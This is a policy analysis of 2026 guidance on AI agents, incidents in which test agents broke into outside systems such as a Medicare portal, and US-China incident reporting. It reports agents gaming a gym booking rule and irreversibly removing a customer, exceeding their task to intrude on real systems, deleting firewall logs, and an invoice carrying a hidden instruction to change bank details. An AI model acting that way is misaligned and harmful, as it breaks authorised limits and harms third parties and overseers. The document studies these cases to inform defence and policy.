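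Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets up an agent. In the agencies' scenario, a customer-support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which nobody has reviewed properly. The system checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result after an attacker has taken over the component. Weak barriers between agents then let the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. The remedies are an approved list of tools and versions, separate zones for different agents, and a fresh permission check before each action.

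Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August, in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian agency linked the case to the guidance's warning about "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. To guard against this, the agencies recommend explicit prohibitions, tests designed to find loopholes, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

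Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a small fault makes several agents keep revising their plans and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results that others accept as true, and one agent selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Operators can reduce these risks by capping the resources each agent may use, checking what passes between agents, and making an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

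Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish why something happened. If several agents each handle a small part of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong, and the logs are scattered, the operator cannot tell which decision caused the error. The agencies advise keeping unified logs that agents cannot alter, and deciding in advance who is responsible for mistakes. They acknowledge that these logs are long and repetitive, so finding the useful parts may be harder than keeping the logs.

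The categories overlap. Under behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and also deletes firewall logs, because someone outside the IT team asked it to. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, so it is equally a privilege failure. As in the hospital example, limiting access reduces the damage whatever the cause.

Some of the other remedies add more AI, such as a second agent that checks tasks against policy, or a group of agents that must agree before a moderately risky action can proceed. These checks may catch random errors, but agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, and each added agent increases the complexity that the agencies warn about.

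### An agent that handles supplier invoices

Suppose a town council buys an agent to process the 1,200 supplier invoices it receives each month. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the council's order and arranges payment. The council at first gives the agent wide permissions to avoid delays, and later narrows them in line with the agencies' advice.

| Area | Permissions before | Permissions after |
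|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads and sends from the finance team's mailboxes | Reads one mailbox for invoices and drafts replies, which staff send |
| Supplier records | Reads and changes them, including bank details | Reads them. Staff make any change |
| Orders and contracts | Opens and edits all of them | Reads the order that belongs to the invoice |
| Payments | Approves and sends them | Prepares them. A clerk approves and sends |
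| Credentials | One permanent key, shared with other agents | Its own identity, with access that expires after each job |
| Add-on tools | Any that the vendor offers | Only versions that the council has checked |
| Logs | Can edit or delete them | A separate system keeps them, and the agent cannot change them |

A criminal emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction to replace a builder's bank details with the criminal's own. With the original permissions, the agent may make the change, and the council's next £40,000 payment to the builder goes to the criminal. With the narrower permissions, the agent may still try to obey, because filters don't catch every hidden instruction, but it cannot change the details, and its failed attempt can alert staff. The new limits also prevent an attacker who takes over an add-on from reading every contract, and prevent the agent from erasing the record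 of a mistake.

Other harms remain:

- A criminal can send a false invoice that matches a real order, and both the agent and the clerk may accept it.
- The agent can misread £1,850 as £18,500. The comparison with the order should catch this, unless the order has no fixed price.
- Fraudsters can telephone the clerk and talk them into changing the bank details.
- If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it still receives the invoices, some of which may contain personal information.

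The clerk's approval is the weakest of the new safeguards. The council receives about 60 invoices per working day, so spending two minutes on each would take two hours. A clerk who has come to trust the agent might spend ten seconds on each, finish in ten minutes and notice very little.

The agencies recommend human approval mainly where an error would be costly or hard to reverse. The council could reserve careful review for large or unusual payments and, after a trial, let the agent pay small bills from established suppliers by itself. If it capped these at £200 each and 20 a day, the agent could lose at most £4,000 a day without anyone's approval. The agencies advise extending an agent's autonomy gradually in this way, but the council has to decide how much it can afford to lose.

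The council also might not need an agent. If suppliers sent invoices on a standard electronic form, an ordinary program could compare the figures with the order without using a language model, which hidden instructions could mislead.

### How far practice follows the advice

Many organisations probably fall short of these standards. Deloitte's *Are you ready to secure AI before it costs you?*, an article about Canadian energy and industrial companies, reports that only 25% of organisations say they have advanced governance for autonomous agents. Deloitte expects the use of agents in Canada to rise over the next two years. The 25% figure is only a rough indication, because Deloitte sells security advice and the organisations rated themselves. It also does not measure how many agents already have access to sensitive data or critical systems, which matters most here. The agencies wrote that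 agents support "mission-critical capabilities", so the practice they advise against must already exist, but they gave no numbers.

The agencies have continued to promote and extend the advice. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review it. Another notice from the directorate, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, concerns the software that connects a model to tools and controls what the model may do. Mascellino (2026) reported in August that Britain's NCSC had called for isolated environments, human oversight and tight limits on agents' access.

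In October, Britain and Canada took a small step towards turning such advice into a standard. They renewed their partnership on AI security and agreed to work on compatible standards, according to the government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Their plan covers AI security in general, so any requirements for agents would still need drafting.

### Developers' own test agents

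In the summer of 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's and an Australian government portal. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The May guidance covers developers, and some of its advice fits these cases well. The agencies recommend training agents in simulated environments, testing them in isolation before release, and building in limits on the damage they can do. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recounts how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had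 been told they were in an offline simulation. Proper isolation would have prevented those breaches, whatever the models tried to do.

The central advice about low-risk tasks is much less useful to a developer. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack requires giving it a dangerous task, and the agencies themselves recommend drawing out an agent's full range of abilities and testing it with different levels of access, including access to the web.

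Expert public bodies can also lose control of a test. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and online projects in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see what the models could do, so the result is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

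The guidance has a more serious gap for people affected by someone else's agent. The agencies tell organisations to prepare for the compromise of an agent and to share information about threats, but give no instructions for notifying an outsider whose system an agent has entered. They mainly want to protect the operator, but in the gym case, the customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no control over the agent.

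In October, the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA addressed part of this problem without their foreign partners by publishing practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) counts ten voluntary practices, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action by an agent that exceeds the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker having told it to do so. The term gives developers a common name for the summer's events, which were not typical intrusions.

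The Mitiga executive objects that the American practices do little for victims. He counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them. He also objects that the American agencies recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts. His company works in security, so he has an interest in the subject, but his criticism is specific and easy to check. The May guidance is stronger here because it covers identity and access in detail, and a developer would benefit from using both documents.

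By the end of October, the Australian agency had written in its annual threat report that threats had recently emerged from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*). In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would probably include rules on AI, focused on reporting and disclosing incidents. A legal duty to report could help victims in a way that voluntary advice to operators cannot.

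### Joint statements after May

On 22 June the heads of the same six agencies warned business leaders about the cyber abilities of the newest models. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, adding that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They want boards and executives to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility, and list five actions:

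1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed.
2. Install security updates faster, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
4. Restrict who can reach critical systems, and review permissions regularly.
5. Rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies acknowledge that none of this is new. They added a short timescale and the personal authority of six agency heads, which may help a security manager who needs money from a reluctant board. They did not name a model or publish evidence for the forecast. CyberScoop understood them to expect advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, and noted that they cited no classified sources. The Australian agency's October report supports the general direction of the forecast, with criminals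 and state-backed hackers using AI at greater scale. But that agency had also signed the June forecast, so its report is not independent confirmation. In November, Britain's NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure would come within two years.

The June statement is also in tension with the May guidance. The agency heads argue that attackers already use AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same. But security work often involves sensitive data and critical systems, and in May the agencies told organisations not to give agents broad access to these. The two positions are compatible if AI finds flaws and flags unusual activity while people decide how to respond, but that is slower, and speed was the reason for using AI. Information Age's *Call to action* reports that an Australian Signals Directorate spokesperson, asked how companies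 should adopt AI, pointed to existing advice. The agency's July follow-up recommends live monitoring and a means of stopping an agent, which partly resolves the conflict.

A third joint document, in late October, dealt with the supply of AI. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the Canadian agency published it with four of the other five agencies, all but the NSA. Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text, and agents use many tokens because they reprocess earlier material at each step. An attacker can exploit this by keeping a system working until the organisation reaches its usage limit or runs up a huge bill. The agencies advise reserving capacity for cyber defence and watching for sudden increases in use, which can also be a sign of data theft. They tell operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual alternatives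 ready. The council in the example would likewise need clerks who can still process invoices when the agent stops.

Some of the year's more specific warnings about frontier models came from American agencies alone. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, training one model on the answers of another. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

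Britain's agency did not sign the December statement but publicly supported it. According to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters the next day that organisations must meet the existing deadlines for new encryption "because of the new discovery". American and British authorities already aimed to complete the change by the start of 2031.

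## Warning other governments of an AI incident

The Five Eyes agencies can warn the world that frontier models are becoming more dangerous, but telling a government about a specific incident that affects it has proved harder. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company told the government only after almost twelve weeks. In September the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a line of contact for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

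### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

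The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

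OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The delay is more serious. The table uses Australian time, so the breach is dated early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| What happened | Dates | Days |
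|---|---|---|
| The breach goes unrecorded | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but does not tell Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The warning makes its way to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have found it slightly earlier, so the boundary between the first two periods is approximate. Still, more than half of the 92 days probably passed before anyone noticed. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and the Australian government had not detected it. A duty to report promptly could have eliminated most of the 29 days but would not have shortened the first 54.

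OpenAI and the Australian government were both partly to blame for the last nine days of the delay. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there check the inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

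### The hearing of 6 October and what followed

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He explained the delay by saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

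Waiting for facts was a poor reason to delay the warning. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email, while OpenAI had spent at least four weeks on its own checks. The owner of a system can inspect it directly, so the agency could probably have established the facts sooner if it had received an early warning, even an incomplete one. Kwon conceded to the inquiry that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI had by then told the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours, which suggests that a much shorter deadline is practical.

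Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September but heard nothing about the breach. Kwon said Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and said they would accept a law requiring them to do so. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to develop its own standard.

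Australia has since announced plans but has not changed the law. The inquiry's first advice, sent to Albanese on 12 October, was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review. One is to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, but it sets no start date for such a rule.

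Ministers publicly went further than that recommendation, promising a regulator that could punish companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They have withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what it concluded about the government's own failure to detect the breach. The investigation was continuing on 10 November, and legislation is expected in 2027.

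The inquiry's final report makes 46 recommendations, which the law firm Piper Alderman summarises in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). They include clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The committee also proposes barring regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain information that the companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity, although regulators could still investigate independently. This would remove one reason for a company to keep quiet, but it would make some penalties harder to impose. British law does not require incident reporting either, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

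### No agreement required earlier notice

Australia and the United States had both endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and belonged to the same network of safety institutes, and their agencies had co-signed guidance since 2023. None of these arrangements required anyone to tell the Australian government about the breach.

The summit declarations create no duties, and the Network has no arrangement for emergencies. OpenAI's promise of openness at Seoul does not cover warning a system's owner that OpenAI's model has entered it. The 2023 guidelines advise providers to share what they learn from incidents but do not specify how soon or with whom. The guidance on AI agents, published seven weeks before the breach, does not specify this either.

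Even with a promise between the two governments, the US government could have warned Australia only if OpenAI had first told US officials, and the United States has no general requirement that companies disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. California's frontier AI law has rules on reporting incidents, but a report to a state authority reaches a foreign government only if somebody passes it on.

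Australia and the United States are close intelligence partners whose officials talk constantly. A warning between rivals would have to travel without that help.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May to hold talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). The leaders approved a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit later that week.

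The White House fact sheet and the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes, are nearly identical in substance. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese ministry expected it in November.

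The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and states that the leaders agreed on this term, while the Chinese ministry writes "AI" throughout the passages quoted. The difference is mostly political, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. It could still cause trouble if officials ever had to decide whether an accident with an ordinary AI agent was an "SI incident".

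The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. American officials were more specific about what they opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

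Bessent set out the American plan on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He described exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, and a direct line for reporting serious incidents. *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, notes that he did not say whether the line was working. According to Mint, he also warned in the speech against illusions about the two countries' differences over AI, and said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

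### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough.

A day later, Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks includes such an agreement, according to VOA.

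Bessent's words leave the scope of the agreement uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In another remark, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke only of "major" military operations. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, but a rule limited to "major" operations might cover only the decision to start a campaign. "Involved" is also vague, because it would include an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

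Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's advice. He added that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

That day, Trump and Xi also issued a written declaration with Vladimir Putin reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported. They issued no such text on AI, perhaps because they had no time to negotiate one or because one side did not want one. Until both governments confirm the AI understanding in the same words, it is best treated as an American official's account of a conversation.

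It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI, which officials could count as an exchange of views, but neither government is known to have announced a session of the dialogue itself. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

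### What a working channel needs

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets into the computers that run a Chinese port, and the cranes stop. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide within hours whether it is an attack.

The two governments need to agree on what counts as an incident before either can send a warning. Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The port case would qualify under both. The Medicare breach would qualify under Triolo's test but not Chan's, and probably not under the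 national security threshold that Bessent proposed in September.

A low threshold also carries a risk, because officials who receive many trivial warnings may miss a serious one. Two levels of warning might solve this, with minor intrusions reported to technical staff and serious ones to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argued that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should be reported quickly to both countries' leaders.

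Someone also has to be available to receive the warning. Bessent and He have led the talks, but neither can be on call every night. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutions. Those staff would need the authority to wake a minister, and their counterparts would need to know who they are. Without a named contact, even a warning to a friendly country can end up in an inbox for the general public, as OpenAI's email did.

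Deadlines have to cover both the company's report to its own government and that government's report to the other one. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise officials in Washington may learn about the port from Beijing. The deadline should run from the first credible sign of trouble, with corrections to follow. If OpenAI had been under a 48-hour rule from 12 August, Canberra would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did.

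Governments need to settle in advance what the warning will contain. The Chinese port would want to know when the agent got in, how, what it changed, whether it was still active and whom to call back. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was fairly good, since the company described the flaw and the files involved, stated what it had not found and offered evidence. Such openness is risky between rivals, because an American description of the flaw would help the port repair it but might also teach Chinese hackers how to enter ports elsewhere that run the same software. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

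The last requirement, a way to check the warning, is the hardest to meet. The port could compare the times and network addresses in the message with its own logs. That would confirm that the intrusion happened as described, but not that it was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche similarly wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Americans could announce when they would shut the agent down, and the Chinese could watch whether the activity stopped. This would show that the Americans had regained control, but not that they had meant no harm.

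| Requirement | In the Medicare case | Public for the US-China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | None. OpenAI used its own judgement | No |
| Named contacts | None. The email went to a public inbox | Only the lead negotiators |
| Deadline | None | No |
| Agreed content | None. OpenAI chose what to include | No |
| A way to check the warning | Services Australia tested its own server | No |

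The American and Chinese governments may have settled some of this privately, and they have good reason not to publish telephone numbers. But it would be a mistake to keep the definition of a reportable incident secret, because companies have to know what to report.

### The Cold War hotline as a comparison

Berkowitz says some people have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real link between Washington and Moscow carried written messages. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set it up after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive.

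During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean were on their way to investigate an attack on a US ship. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flight for an intervention in the war. An AI channel would need to serve a very similar purpose in the port example.

The hotline was much less useful when one side had something to hide. When President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly dismissed as untrue. The hotline allowed a quick reply but could not ensure that it was honest, and the exchange did not stop the invasion.

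A further problem with an AI channel is that a government may have no idea what a private company's agents are doing, whereas Johnson knew where his aircraft were going. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself apparently did not know for weeks, so there would have been nothing to report over a direct line to Canberra for most of that summer.

Contacts can also lapse when relations are bad, which is when they matter most. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted the resumption of military-to-military dialogue among the White House's most successful results from President Joe Biden's meeting with Xi that November. An AI channel between the same two governments could lapse in the same way.

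### A useful start or a substitute for limits

Supporters of the channel do not claim it would make AI models safe. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He told a panel that talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction". After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI and promising long-term prospects for cooperation.

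A modest channel also suits how both governments approach international cooperation, because neither would have to give up a model, a chip or a military project to answer a message. China has endorsed several summit declarations that place no duties on its developers, and the Trump administration rejects anything resembling international control.

The main complaint against a hotline is that it deals with accidents after they have begun and leaves the United States and China free to build the systems that cause them. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said after Shenzhen that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, yet he has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent argued that America's technological lead was the best defence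 against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for developing faster. Leaders who can point to a hotline may find it easier to put off harder questions, including the calls in Congress for a pause.

The criticism that the channel substitutes for a stricter agreement would be stronger if it had displaced one, but McGuire's and Chan's assessments suggest that it did not. A government that can explain an accident within hours is also less likely to face retaliation for it. The more immediate objection is that the channel may not yet exist in usable form. Almost seven weeks after the September summit, Bessent was still describing it as a plan.

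Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The United States could make partial progress without waiting for Beijing by requiring its AI companies to tell it when their agents enter somebody else's systems. That rule would benefit allies such as Australia even if a channel with China were never established.

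## Binding rules and verification

A binding limit on AI development would aim to prevent accidents, while an incident channel between Washington and Beijing can help only after one has happened. Beyond declarations, governments have so far produced only a public reporting framework for AI companies and a human rights treaty that is not yet in force. A stricter agreement between rivals would need a way for each party to verify that the other is complying, and much of the technology for that does not exist yet.

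### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements by three properties. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give to a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply it.

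An agreement can be strong on one of the three properties and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Most AI agreements are weak on at least two of the properties. The comparisons in the table's last column come from Abbott and colleagues' examples, while the ratings apply their test to later texts.

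| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Similar older case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Low | Low | Low | The Group of 7 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Low | Medium | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| European standard on AI security | Low | High | Low | Other technical standards |
| Council of Europe AI convention | High, once in force | Low | Low | Vienna Ozone Convention of 1985 |

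A state that breaks a binding rule owes reparation to the states it injures, and they may respond with proportionate measures of their own. It also has to defend itself by arguing about the rule's text, its exceptions and the facts, because national interest alone is not an acceptable justification. If a state departs from a non-binding declaration, other governments can only criticise it or apply political pressure.

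Precision is especially important in agreements between states. A national law can forbid reckless driving without setting a speed limit, because a court will decide what counts as reckless. Few international agreements have such a court, so the state whose conduct is in question usually interprets the rule itself. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness, since each company judges whether its own model is too risky.

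Even a binding treaty may be easy to leave. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that thought it was losing an AI race could use such a clause much as Anthropic used its right to revise its own policy.

Weak agreements sometimes grow stronger. The Vienna Ozone Convention was binding but vague, and two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, with precise limits on the substances that damage the ozone layer. They later added a procedure for dealing with countries that failed to comply. But Abbott and colleagues do not claim that this is typical. The rules on whaling stayed about as strong, and those on exchange rates became weaker.

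### Why governments choose non-binding agreements

Non-binding agreements are quick to make, attract many members and are easy to revise. The 2023 guidelines on secure AI development appeared less than a month after Bletchley, and the New Delhi declaration has about 90 signatories. Ease of revision is particularly valuable in AI, because a test or threshold may be out of date within a year. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that states often choose softer arrangements for reasons like these, and not just because they failed to get a treaty.

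According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the main drawbacks of treaty negotiations are that they are expensive, may fail, and bring benefits only years later. A framework treaty can reduce the delay because governments agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later. Even this is slow compared with AI development. The tobacco treaty's parties adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, and it took effect in 2018.

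The case against non-binding agreements is that governments and companies can ignore them with few consequences. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examines a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. The researchers asked informed people in four rich countries about the code's effects after eleven months and again after four years. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. This is only one code, and informants may overlook gradual effects, but the finding is a reason not to assume that voluntary agreements become effective with time.

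Easy revision is also a weakness when an agreement is supposed to restrain competitors. A company or government will give up an advantage more readily if it expects the others to be held to the same promise next year. Voluntary texts are a reasonable choice for testing methods and security advice, where everyone who takes part benefits from cooperation. They are poorly suited to limits on development, because each party would have to give up something valuable.

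### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Binding agreements have a mixed record too. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties among more than two countries. The researchers went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

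These studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which expresses how clearly an effect stands out from chance. This made the studies comparable, but a z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. The analysis is therefore better at showing whether treaties had a detectable effect than how large it was.

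Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their parties intended. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, report no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to reductions.

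For treaties outside trade and finance, the team examined four features that negotiators can include: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed potential to make treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

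That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Countries decide for themselves which treaties to join, and those that accept sanctions may already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack good studies. The effect of a treaty that prevents a rare disaster is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the disasters that did not happen. The team did not compare treaties with non-binding agreements, so their results do not show that a declaration would have done better.

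Still, negotiators on AI should take the finding about oversight seriously. If inspectors discover a violation but there are no consequences, the violator has little reason to stop. The team also found suggestive evidence that treaties negotiated by smaller groups had larger effects. If the pattern holds, a few countries with frontier developers may achieve more than a meeting of ninety delegations.

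*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements rest on reciprocity, because a country that breaks its promise can lose the concessions it received in return. That advantage would be hard to copy for a limit on AI, which would resemble disarmament because one country's uncontrolled model could harm all the others. In disarmament, every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, which is why independent inspection matters so much.

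Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a trade-like penalty: countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. The agency would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Losing access to chips would hurt most countries that want to develop frontier AI, but it would be much less of a threat to the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, or to China, which is developing its own.

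### The G7 code and the Council of Europe treaty

The G7 countries issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that year, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

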